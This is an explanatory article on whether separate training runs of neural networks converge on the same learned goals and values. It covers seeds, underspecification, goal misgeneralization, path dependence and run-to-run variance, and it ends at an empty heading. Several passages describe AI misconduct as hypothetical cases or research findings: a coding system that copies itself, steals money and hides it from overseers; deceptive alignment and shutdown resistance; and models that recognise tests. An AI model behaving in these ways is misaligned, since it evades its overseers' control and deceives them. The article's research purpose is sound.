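# Whether different training runs converge on the same learned values or goals

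## What it means for two training runs to learn the same thing

Training a neural network involves random choices. If a developer repeats the training with the same data and settings but different random choices, the two networks usually have similar test scores, but their internal numbers differ almost everywhere. Whether they also share goals and values is a question for AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Researchers can study this question using learning theory or by training the same network many times and comparing the results. Either way, they have to define "the same", because two networks can match in one respect and differ in another.

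### How training works and where chance comes in

A network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and scores the outputs with a formula called the loss, which is high when they are wrong. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch. After many thousands of steps, the loss stops falling much and the developer keeps the final weights. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure, from starting weights to final model.

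Developers train chatbots in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, or reinforcement learning, in which the training program scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each stage involves its own random choices, so two assistants can share a base model and still come from different post-training runs.

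Most of the randomness in a training run comes from the random seed, a number the software uses to generate the run's random choices. The seed usually determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Hardware can also make training runs differ, even when the seed is fixed. Computers round after every addition, so (a+b)+c and a+(b+c) can differ in the last digit. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that graphics processors split long sums into pieces and combine them in an order that depends on the chip and the software library. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform, but identical results are generally not guaranteed across processor types or software versions.

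The rounding differences are tiny, but training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured one at 0.003 percent of an operation's output. They trained a small image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight between runs, by the smallest amount the computer can store. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41 percent of the test images correctly and the other 31 percent. Both finished at about 90 percent. They also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness. Pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7 percent of the test images, whether the networks differed in initialization, data order or rounding.

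That result came from a small network in 2021, but a later test on language models supports it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. With five models per condition, these figures are too imprecise to rank the sources of randomness, but they suggest that it makes little difference which one an experimenter changes to produce another run.

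### Five levels of agreement

Two runs could end with the same weights or form the same representations, the patterns of internal activity a network uses to encode its inputs. They could make the same predictions on inputs like the training data. They could also behave alike out of distribution, on inputs that differ from the training data in a way that matters to the task. And they could have the same goals or values.

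Two models with identical weights would also match at every other level, since they compute the same thing on the same hardware. Separate training runs do not produce identical weights, but they can learn the same thing without them. For example, renumbering the units inside a layer and moving their connections along with them changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. Agreement at any of the other levels does not guarantee agreement at the next.

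In a hypothetical example, a company trains the controller of a cleaning robot twice, with different random seeds. Training rewards the robot for reaching its charging dock before the battery runs out, and the dock stands on a green mat in every training office. The resulting controllers, A and B, have different weights but matching representations, with one pattern of activity encoding the dock's location and another encoding the mat's. Both reach the dock every time in familiar offices. When a cleaner moves the mat to the far end of the corridor, A still drives to the dock, but B drives just as skillfully to the mat and stays there until its battery dies. A's final layers use the dock's location while B's use the mat's, and no test in an office where the dock stood on the mat could have revealed this difference.

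A different out-of-distribution test, such as dimming the lights, could have missed the difference too. Both robots might have reached the dock, and the testers would have recorded agreement between two systems with different goals. Matching representations also don't guarantee good performance in familiar offices. A third controller could have the same map of the dock and mat and still clip the doorframes because its last layer is bad at converting the map into steering.

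Yang and Park (2026) found something similar for a skill rather than a goal. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, they pretrained 278 small networks that differed only in seed. The data were statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, which appeared only as code strings. Final losses all fell within a 5 percent band. They then trained each network further to compute the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. Each example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, never a mixture. The median network reached 89 percent accuracy on new examples of this kind. On sets that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 percent to 50 percent, depending on the pretraining seed.

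Yang and Park also tried to repair two of the poor networks by training them to imitate a good one. Imitating its outputs changed little, since the networks already agreed with it on 81 percent of next tokens (the characters of the text). Agreement rose to 83 or 84 percent, and accuracy on mixed sets stayed at about 7 percent. Imitating its internal activity raised accuracy to 27 and 28 percent. The networks had therefore produced largely the same outputs from different representations, and that difference affected their later performance. The experiment used a toy world, but copying representations also helped in two small public language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

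### Underspecification

The robot's training data fitted two aims equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this condition its standard treatment. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The algebraic analogy is a system with more unknowns than equations: x + y = 10 has endless solutions, and nothing in the equation favours one. The developer gets some model from the set of equally good ones, and small matters such as the seed can determine which. (How far the final model depends on the course of training, and not only on data, architecture and objective, goes by the name of path dependence.)

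D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a similar-looking failure in which the training data favor the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a model that used it scored better, and one would expect every run to learn the same defect. With underspecification, by contrast, the defect varies from run to run. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that they learned the right rule, since they could all have learned to look for ink.

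Underspecification also comes in degrees. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures it by how many models can be trained that match on familiar data but differ elsewhere, and concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some degree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared models across several initializations and data orders. Initialization and data order changed out-of-distribution behaviour by similar amounts, though neither affected accuracy on familiar inputs.

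### What counts as a learned goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "goal" without claiming that a system wants anything, though it is natural to describe robot B as wanting the mat. Under the paper's definition, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing a task well there, without further training. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it.

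One definition of learning the wrong goal sets three conditions. The system behaves well in the training setting but badly in a new one. It visibly keeps its abilities in the new setting. It also scores close to the best possible there on some non-trivial task, and we may attribute that task to it as its goal. The second and third conditions are the useful ones for comparing runs, because the first excludes runs that learned the intended goal, and those runs have goals too.

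One of their examples is an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully around obstacles while its reward fell further below zero. This behaviour supports attributing to the agent the goal of following its partner. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of ability and gives no grounds for attributing any goal.

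A learned goal is the outcome a trained system competently brings about when cues that coincided in training no longer do. Later experiments with maze-running agents use this idea. Which goal we attribute to a system always depends on the setting, and the attribution can be a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues trained another agent only on short games, where monsters were nearly always present and so collecting shields made sense. In longer games, once the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long games, but it did not ignore the apples. Its goal lay between the intended one and the most mistaken one. Shah and colleagues name random initialization as one factor that decides which of two equally good functions a run ends up with, but they did not set out to measure how often it does so.

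### How researchers measure values in language models

A chatbot faces far more varied situations than a robot with one dock, and a single goal rarely describes its behavior. For such systems, a more useful concept is learned values, meaning the stable pattern of preferences a model states or acts on across many choices. Researchers study these values in three main ways.

One way to compare models' values is to force them to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options swapped, because the order can affect the answer, and fitted numerical utilities to the results. This format cannot register indifference. Mahajan,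 Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models also answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and the share of such answers ranged from 48 to 100 percent, depending on the model. This matters when comparing training runs, because if two models are indifferent but have to choose, an accident of wording can make them appear to disagree or agree.

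Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire that asked them to rate 300 descriptions of themselves, 30 times each. The answers were very consistent, but they barely predicted how the models behaved. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-ratings and human raters' judgments of their actual replies was 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

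In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on specific test questions, then to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". The general answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself did (correlations of 0.28 and 0.24, respectively). Models seem to describe themselves mostly from a common picture of what AI assistants are like. Two runs could therefore fill in a questionnaire identically because both absorbed that picture, even if they behave differently.

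The remaining method is to put the model in a situation and look at its conduct. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built scenarios from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, each with a choice of actions that express different values. The choices of ten models correlated only 0.32 with their own answers to a standard values questionnaire. (For the human participants the figure was 0.41, so people should not feel too superior.)

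Scenarios also have three weaknesses, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026): test sets cover too few situations, testers pick unusually difficult prompts, and models sometimes recognize a test. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual. It might also behave worse, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. This problem may be partly unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks worth testing arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so the task itself reveals that it is a test.

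Williams and colleagues' remedy is to have the new model write the next reply in real past conversations. Their forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur after release were generally within a factor of two to five, though one was off by a factor of 21. The method is an improvement for ordinary use, but it helps less with rare situations, which past conversations seldom contain and where differences between runs may be largest.

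### Shared means and shared ends

In the alignment literature, "convergence" can also refer to instrumental convergence, the claim that capable agents with different final goals would seek similar means, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Shah and colleagues tell a story, which they call quite implausible as written, about a programming system whose learned goal is to have people click the "merge" button that accepts its code. It runs illicit copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and hides all this from its overseers. The copies and money would be just as useful to a system with an entirely different goal.

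Training runs could converge on instrumental goals without converging on final goals, or the reverse. If two runs both resist shutdown in a test, that is little evidence that they share a final goal. Good behaviour in both runs is also little evidence of a shared goal. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves during training exactly like a system with the intended goal, because it knows its developers would shut it down for acting badly.

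### From one tested model to the next

Developers and outside evaluators test particular models, and people then draw conclusions about the recipe, such as that its data and post-training produce a safe assistant. This inference is sound only to the extent that another run of the recipe would have come out the same in the respects that matter. Few people check, because repeating a training run is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs, since its pretraining experiments with 3-billion-parameter models already used about 1.07 trillion tokens of text. In the one configuration that was repeated, the gains on downstream tasks were in the same direction across all three seeds.

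Researchers have compared safety measurements across training runs less often. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five copies of each model on the same data with different seeds and scored how often the copies complied with harmful requests. The extra training made every model markedly more harmful, but the size of the increase varied between runs. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though randomness in generating the answers contributed to the gap. An evaluator who tested only the first copy would have correctly concluded that this training erodes safety, but would have underestimated the damage in the second.

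## Theoretical reasons for and against convergence

Whether two runs of the same training recipe converge depends on whether training preserves, reduces or adds to the random differences between them. Examples small enough to work through by hand show how each can happen.

### A network with two weights

A network might receive two numbers, x1 and x2, and predict w1·x1 + w2·x2. The correct answer is always x1, but in the training data x2 always equals x1. The prediction on a training example is therefore (w1 + w2)·x1, which is right whenever the weights add up to 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights do. For example, (1, 0) relies on the correct input, (0, 1) on the coincidental one, and (0.5, 0.5) on both equally.

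Let the loss be half the squared error. On an example where both inputs equal x, the gradient for both w1 and w2 is (w1 + w2 − 1)·x². Gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to both weights at every step. Their sum moves towards 1, but their difference, w1 − w2, never changes.

Suppose one run starts at (0.3, −0.3). The weights add up to 0, so training has to add 0.5 to each, and the run ends at (0.8, 0.2). A second run starts at (−0.3, 0.3) and ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both have a loss of zero. For an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the correct answer is 1, but the first network predicts 0.8 and the second predicts 0.2.

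The whole disagreement comes from the initialization. Data order makes no difference here, because every example pushes the weights in the same direction. A training example in which x1 and x2 differ would help, because it would supply the missing second equation and leave (1, 0) as the only perfect solution. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would longer training, because the gradient is zero once the weights add up to 1.

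Weight decay, a common addition to training, can also bring the runs together. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The difference between the weights shrinks by the same fraction, and the gradient doesn't restore it. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step removes a thousandth of each weight. The initial difference of 0.6 falls to 0.22 after 1,000 steps and to 0.004 after 5,000. The gradient keeps the sum close to 1, so both runs end near (0.5, 0.5).

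The two networks now agree, but when only x1 is present they both predict about 0.5 instead of 1. The first network was closer to the right answer before weight decay made it match the second.

### When an agent's choices select its data

Both of those runs used identical examples. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the agent's own actions, so a chance difference early in training can change which examples a run learns from later.

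In a simple example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which always earns a reward of 1. It keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the probability of the first action is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first action's score minus the second's. The scores start equal, so this probability starts at 0.5. After each choice, the basic policy-gradient rule with a step size of 1 raises the chosen action's score by the reward times one minus that action's probability, and lowers the other score by the same amount.

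If the agent happens to sample the first action, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of choosing it again rises to 0.73. Sampling it a second time raises the probability to 0.82. In another run, the agent might sample the second action twice, which would lower the first action's probability to 0.18. The two agents would then favor different actions, though neither has found a better action than the other.

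The habit can still reverse. If the agent had drawn the second action when the first had a probability of 0.73, that probability would have dropped to 0.39. But training doesn't pull the two runs back together either. The agent chooses the first action with probability p, which widens the gap between the scores by 2(1 − p), and the second with probability 1 − p, which narrows the gap by 2p. These changes average to zero, so the scores move only because of which actions the agent happens to sample. Once a preference is strong, it tends to last, because the agent rarely samples the alternative.

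Many practical algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, and reinforce only actions that do better. In this example the baseline would equal the reward of 1, so the probabilities would stay at 0.5. But a baseline provides no information about strategies the agent has never tried. If two runs find different good strategies early, each will mostly collect data about its own.

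### High and low path dependence

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), alignment researchers Hebbar and Hubinger divide path dependence, or how much the course of training affects the final model, into several separate claims. They suspect that these claims tend to be true together but have not shown it. Several concern circuits, which are sets of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The table contrasts the two extremes of path dependence.

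| Question | Maximum path dependence | Minimum path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do runs with different seeds end alike? | No, because early circuits vary and shape the final model | Yes |
| Do small changes to the training set-up matter? | Yes | No |
| Does a mid-training inspection predict the final model? | Usually | Often not, because late training can change a lot |
| Do early interventions last? | Yes | Later training tends to undo them |
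| Do early circuits survive? | Yes | Better ones often replace them |
| Can a fixed rule, such as a preference for small circuits, predict the result? | No, one has to follow the order of learning | Yes |

Training runs that disagree might produce models that fall into a few distinct clusters, or models that spread along a continuum. With clusters, for example, each model might answer a set of five related questions either all "yes" or all "no". In that case, a small disturbance midway through training might have no lasting effect, while a larger one might permanently move the model into another cluster.

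Path dependence could be high because whatever a network learns first can remove the error signal that would have taught it something else. For example, a network that already recognizes cows by the grass around them makes few mistakes that would push it to learn their shape. Grokking, however, could favor convergence. In grokking, a network that has memorized its training examples abruptly switches to a general rule after much further training. This late change could wipe out the early circuits in which two runs differed.

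Path dependence matters for testing models partway through training. If developers can identify a model's goals at the halfway point, while it is still fairly simple, but not once it is finished, then under high path dependence the early result probably still holds at the end. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a model that can develop either of two incompatible features, one that goes with corrigibility (accepting correction from its overseers) and one that goes with deceptive alignment (behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later). If the first feature to form persists, finding the corrigible one mid-training suggests that the finished model will be corrigible too. In another version, a component that forms late destroys both features, and a safety property that had looked stable disappears near the end of training.

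If path dependence is low, two companies that follow roughly the same recipe should get similar models, and a safety finding at one should apply at the other. If it is high, they might have to copy each other's procedures very exactly to get the same results, particularly if alignment is more sensitive to small changes than capability is. A careless copy would be easier to notice if alignment and capability are closely linked, because the model would also be visibly less capable.

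Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether a developer can always have at least one kind of consistency, either over time within a run or between runs. The small examples suggest that this isn't always possible. In the two-weight network without weight decay, the difference between the weights is the same at every step, so an early inspection predicts the final difference perfectly, but that difference varies between runs. With weight decay, early inspections are misleading but the runs converge. The two-action agent has neither kind of consistency, since its early preference can reverse with one draw and separate runs drift to different preferences.

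Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about whether training is path dependent, and one commenter on their post questioned whether there is a single answer. The commenter argued that some training processes are clearly path dependent, including much of reinforcement learning, where papers routinely report different results for different seeds, while others might not be. Developers could then choose a training process based on how path dependent it is. Path dependence is also easier to demonstrate than to rule out, since a single pair of divergent runs can demonstrate it, but ruling it out would require showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

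Another commenter expected the kind that matters for safety to come mainly from training in which a model's behaviour affects the data it later trains on, as with the two-action agent. Training a model to predict a fixed body of text has no such feedback loop by default.

Someone offered to bet that most current architectures show essentially no path dependence, because results replicate so well. A respondent described a small network learning to separate two classes of points. Training it with a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps, then removing the penalty, produced a different boundary from training without the penalty throughout. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The respondent argued that even if almost all random seeds led to one end state, a simple deliberate change could still lead to another. Even if only one seed in 10^15 would reach that other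 state by chance, selecting it would take only about 50 yes-or-no choices.

A further participant accepted all this but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference across the runs that training normally produces. That is the right standard for judging whether a repeat with a new seed would agree. It is less reassuring for comparisons across laboratories, because companies also change the training itself, and they choose those changes deliberately rather than at random.

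### Training as a kind of random sampling

One argument for low path dependence starts from a training procedure in which each attempt is independent of the ones before it. The procedure draws all of a network's weights at random, and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. This would take far too long on a real task, but the probability of each outcome is easy to write down. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights give a particular function f, meaning a particular way of labelling inputs. If f fits the training set S, the procedure returns it with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. P(f) is called the prior, and P(f)/P(S) the Bayesian posterior. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so the procedure favours simple functions.

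In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, finds the same functions with the same frequencies as choosing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. In their main experiment, they trained a small network a million times on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave identical labels to 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million samples from an approximation to the random procedure that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

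There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 percent of the trained networks and 90 percent of the random samples. The two estimates of each labelling's probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with clothing images, film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements, and with several variants of gradient descent, though the choice of variant had small effects. They concluded that the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the network before training, and that the route gradient descent takes is secondary.

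This is good evidence that training reaches only a small part of the space of possible functions, but a few tens of functions is not full convergence. The networks mislabelled about two of the 100 test images on average, and they did not all mislabel the same ones. The test images also resembled the training images, so the experiment could not show whether the networks would agree out of distribution.

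Even perfect random sampling doesn't guarantee that runs agree, as the two-weight network shows. Suppose both initial weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve. Random sampling keeps only pairs that add up to 1, while gradient descent without weight decay moves every pair until it adds up to 1. Neither changes the spread of the difference between the weights, so both produce exactly the same distribution of networks, and the runs still disagree when only x1 is present. The prior sets the probability of each result, so separate runs converge only if it strongly favours one of the functions that fit the data.

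The basin volume hypothesis, a geometric form of the argument, holds that the odds of training ending in one region of weight space rather than another roughly equal the ratio of their volumes. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI tested a related measure on networks learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They estimated how far they could move a network's weights in random directions before its outputs changed noticeably. This local volume was a poor predictor of learning. Networks with ReLU and GELU activation functions had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked. Because the test compared network designs rather than rival solutions within one design, it casts more doubt on local volume as a measure than on Mingard and colleagues' results.

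### Paths and barriers between solutions

Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and trained networks in the low places. Work on mode connectivity has found that a path of low loss usually joins two trained networks, so separate runs usually don't end in separate valleys. The two-weight network is the simplest case, since every point on the straight line from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) has a loss of zero.

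Hebbar and Hubinger mention such paths as a possible reason for low path dependence, since a run with no ridge around it isn't trapped. But there may also be nothing to move it. On the flat floor of the two-weight valley, the gradient is zero, so the network stays where it first arrived unless something like weight decay moves it.

The shape of the path also matters. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and others on CIFAR-10 images with an added box whose position gave away the class. Randomizing the box's position badly reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with the box and left that of the others unchanged, so the two groups relied on different mechanisms. The researchers could connect networks from different groups by curved paths of low loss, but along the straight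 line between them the loss rose to a barrier, even after the units were renumbered to line the networks up as well as possible.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier on the straight line between two networks, after allowing for renumbering, always means that the networks use different mechanisms. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer, but their experiments on larger networks support it. The reverse does not hold, since the two-weight networks rely on different inputs and have no barrier between them. They note that any two solutions of a linear system behave this way.

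These barriers have practical consequences because ordinary further training may not cross them. In one test, 60 percent of the original training images contained the box. The researchers then trained the network further on 2,500 clean images, after which it classified 75.7 percent of box-free test images correctly. That looks like a cure. But when they showed it a box that indicated one class on a picture of something else, its answer matched the box 83.4 percent of the time. A method designed to push the network across a barrier reduced this to 8.75 percent, about what guessing would give. (A high learning rate, meaning larger steps, could also change the mechanism, at the risk of damaging useful features.)

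This supports one claim of high path dependence, that mechanisms from early training can survive later training that does nothing to preserve them. It doesn't show that separate runs of the same recipe acquire different mechanisms, because Lubana and colleagues deliberately produced the difference by giving the networks different data.

### Riddled basins

A stronger argument against predictability concerns the initial weights. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of initial weights from which training leads to it. In *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning*, Ly and Gong (2025) argue that these basins are often riddled, meaning that any starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Where this is true, a developer can't ensure that two runs end alike just by starting them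 close together.

The proposed explanation is based on symmetry. If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the networks with this property form a surface that training cannot leave. Training usually pulls nearby networks onto this surface. With large steps, however, the weights may keep jumping chaotically instead of settling, and some jumps land where a small difference between the two units grows instead of shrinking. A network that lands in enough of these places moves away from the surface and ends up elsewhere. The starting points from which this happens are so densely scattered that some lie arbitrarily close to every starting point that leads to the surface.

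Ly and Gong showed this in a network with four weights and eight training examples. Its two hidden units could end up identical or exact opposites, or the weights could grow without limit. They then measured how often two runs that started a tiny distance apart had different outcomes. Halving that fraction would have required starting the runs almost 24 orders of magnitude closer together.

They repeated the exercise with VGG-12, a deeper image classifier, on handwritten digits with 50 percent label noise, using the same data order for every run. A grid of 255 by 255 starting points led to 1,772 different destinations. When they flipped a single bit in one initial network, 60.7 percent of the resulting runs reached the same destination and the rest went elsewhere, so they calculated that two such runs would reach different destinations 47.7 percent of the time. This may explain why Summers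 and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one weight produces as much disagreement as a new seed. The bit-flip result also held on an ordinary processor with fully repeatable arithmetic, which rules out accumulated random errors as the cause.

It is less clear how much the runs differed in what they learned. Each destination is a region of weight space, identified by which units in the last hidden layer had fallen silent. The numbering of units is arbitrary, so two networks with different silent units could still compute much the same function. Ly and Gong say that their theory does not predict how much accuracy will vary between runs, and they observe that performance stays near its best level across them. In the four-weight network, riddling disappeared when the learning rate was low enough. They suggest that riddling also affects large language models because they see similar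 symptoms there, but the grid of training runs needed to check would take too much compute.

Riddling also doesn't contradict the sampling argument. A fair coin is hard to predict and still lands heads half the time. Mingard and colleagues measured how often each result occurs over very many runs, and those frequencies could be stable even if no one can predict where a given run will end up. If riddling is common, though, setting the initial conditions more precisely won't make runs agree. They will agree only if the solutions they can reach behave alike.

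### How long the starting point matters

Weight decay gradually erased the inherited difference in the two-weight network, which raises the question of how long this takes in a real network. The question matters in practice because large systems seldom use plain gradient descent. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post criticized the theory for this reason, saying that developers of large models use AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay.

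In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did more than 6,250 training runs on CIFAR-10, mainly with the nine-layer network ResNet-9. They varied the overall size of the initial random weights over a 25-fold range and trained ten seeds at each size. They measured "initialization memory" as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst sizes.

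With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from about 85 percent with the smallest initial weights to about 59 percent with the largest, a gap of 26.5 percentage points. All of these networks classified at least 99.5 percent of their training images correctly, so fitting the training data did not remove the effect of the initial weights. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the gap almost unchanged.

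Changing the optimizer did shrink the gap, to 4.7 points with AdamW and 4.3 with Adam, which also adapts its steps but has no weight decay. Plain gradient descent could also remove the dependence with the right settings. A tenfold higher learning rate alone left a gap of 23.8 points, but adding strong weight decay cut it to 0.3. A standard well-tuned recipe, which also used momentum and randomly altered copies of the images, had a gap of 0.0 and the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2 percent.

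Das and colleagues explain these results by how much regularization has accumulated, not by the number of passes through the data. For weight decay, this amount is the decay strength times the step size times the number of steps. In the two-weight example, it reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, when over a third of the original difference remains, and 5 after 5,000 steps, when hardly any does. ResNet-9 behaved similarly, with a gap of 17.4 points at about 0.94 and below 1 point at about 4.7. They derived the formula from very small linear networks and present it as a guide, and they don't claim to have proved it for networks like ResNet-9.

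Their conclusion qualifies the sampling argument. They argue that the preference for simple solutions that matters in practice comes largely from regularization during training, and that the preference built into random initial weights persists only under mild training recipes. Low learning rates, large batches and no weight decay all help it persist. Depth also mattered, as large initial weights increasingly prevented networks of 56 and 110 layers from training successfully.

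All of this evidence comes from one kind of image classifier and one dataset, and Das and colleagues name language model pretraining as an important case still to test. They also varied the size of the initial weights, which is different from varying the seed. Because their measure compares averages over ten seeds, a recipe could score zero and still produce ten networks that make different mistakes, as Summers and Dinneen's equally accurate classifiers did.

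## How far repeated runs agree in their predictions

The most precise measurements of how much equally accurate networks differ come from small image classifiers, which need so little compute per run that researchers can train them tens of thousands of times.

### Lucky seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the networks classified an average of 94.42 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.15 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Some runs exceeded 95 percent, so a developer might be tempted to train many copies and keep the best.

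Choosing the run with the highest test score wouldn't help much on new images. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the best quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. The top network on the first half did no better than average on the second. He then estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of similar images by subtracting the variance that comes from using a finite test set. This left a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. For networks trained for only 4 passes through the data, the same estimate was 0.52 points, so longer training made the runs much more alike in accuracy.

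The mistakes looked like independent coin flips, with a different bias for each image. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one difficult image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97 percent would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than 2 percentage points. On familiar images, there was almost no sign that certain mistakes tended to occur together. Such a pattern should have appeared if the networks had fallen into a few distinct types, as some accounts of path dependence suggest.

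### Why runs disagree about as often as they err

Jordan argues that variation in test scores follows from a property called class-wise calibration. For example, if runs trained to tell cats from dogs are calibrated as a group, then among the images that 30 percent of runs label "cat", 30 percent are cats. Other researchers had already found that this is approximately true of neural networks.

Now let q be the fraction of runs that label an image "cat". A randomly chosen run is wrong if it labels a dog "cat", which has probability q(1 − q), or a cat "dog", which has probability (1 − q)q, so its error probability is 2q(1 − q). Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one labels the image "cat" and the other "dog", which also has probability 2q(1 − q). The disagreement rate between runs should therefore equal their error rate, and this remains true with more than two classes. Summers and Dinneen's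 classifiers fit the prediction well, with both rates close to 10 percent.

The same reasoning gives the spread in test scores. For a single image, the variance between runs in whether the answer is right is q(1 − q), half the error rate. Averaging over n images with independent errors divides this by n, so the variance of the test score is about the error rate divided by 2n. With a 5 percent error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the observed spread almost perfectly. (For tasks with more classes he proves only a lower bound.)

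In this sense the variation is unavoidable only if the runs are calibrated as a group. A regularized linear model, which has a single best solution, varied by less than 0.01 points between runs. The variation is mostly harmless for average accuracy on familiar images. It matters more to someone whose case is among the roughly 5 percent on which two equally good networks disagree.

### Unfamiliar images

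Jordan also trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On ordinary ImageNet images, the estimated standard deviation in underlying accuracy across runs was 0.034 percentage points. It was 0.071 on a newer set collected to resemble the original, and between 0.18 and 0.26 on three deliberately different sets. The largest figure was for a set of sketches, on which a batch of 50 runs will typically contain two networks whose accuracy differs by more than a point.

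These differences between networks are real and would remain with more test images. They are also fairly specific to the type of image. Networks that did well on sketches tended to do slightly better on another set that contains many sketch-like images, but no better on ObjectNet, a third shifted set. A developer therefore couldn't rank these runs by a general ability to handle unfamiliar images.

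Jordan leaves the cause open, but he points to an analysis by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) of logistic regression, a simple classification method. They found that behaviour depends more on the initialization when inputs fall outside the range of the training data, much as the two-weight network's answers did when one input was missing. The effect in Jordan's experiment is modest. A spread of a quarter of a point in accuracy doesn't suggest that the networks were processing sketches in fundamentally different ways, although accuracy alone can't rule that out.

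### Whether the source of randomness matters

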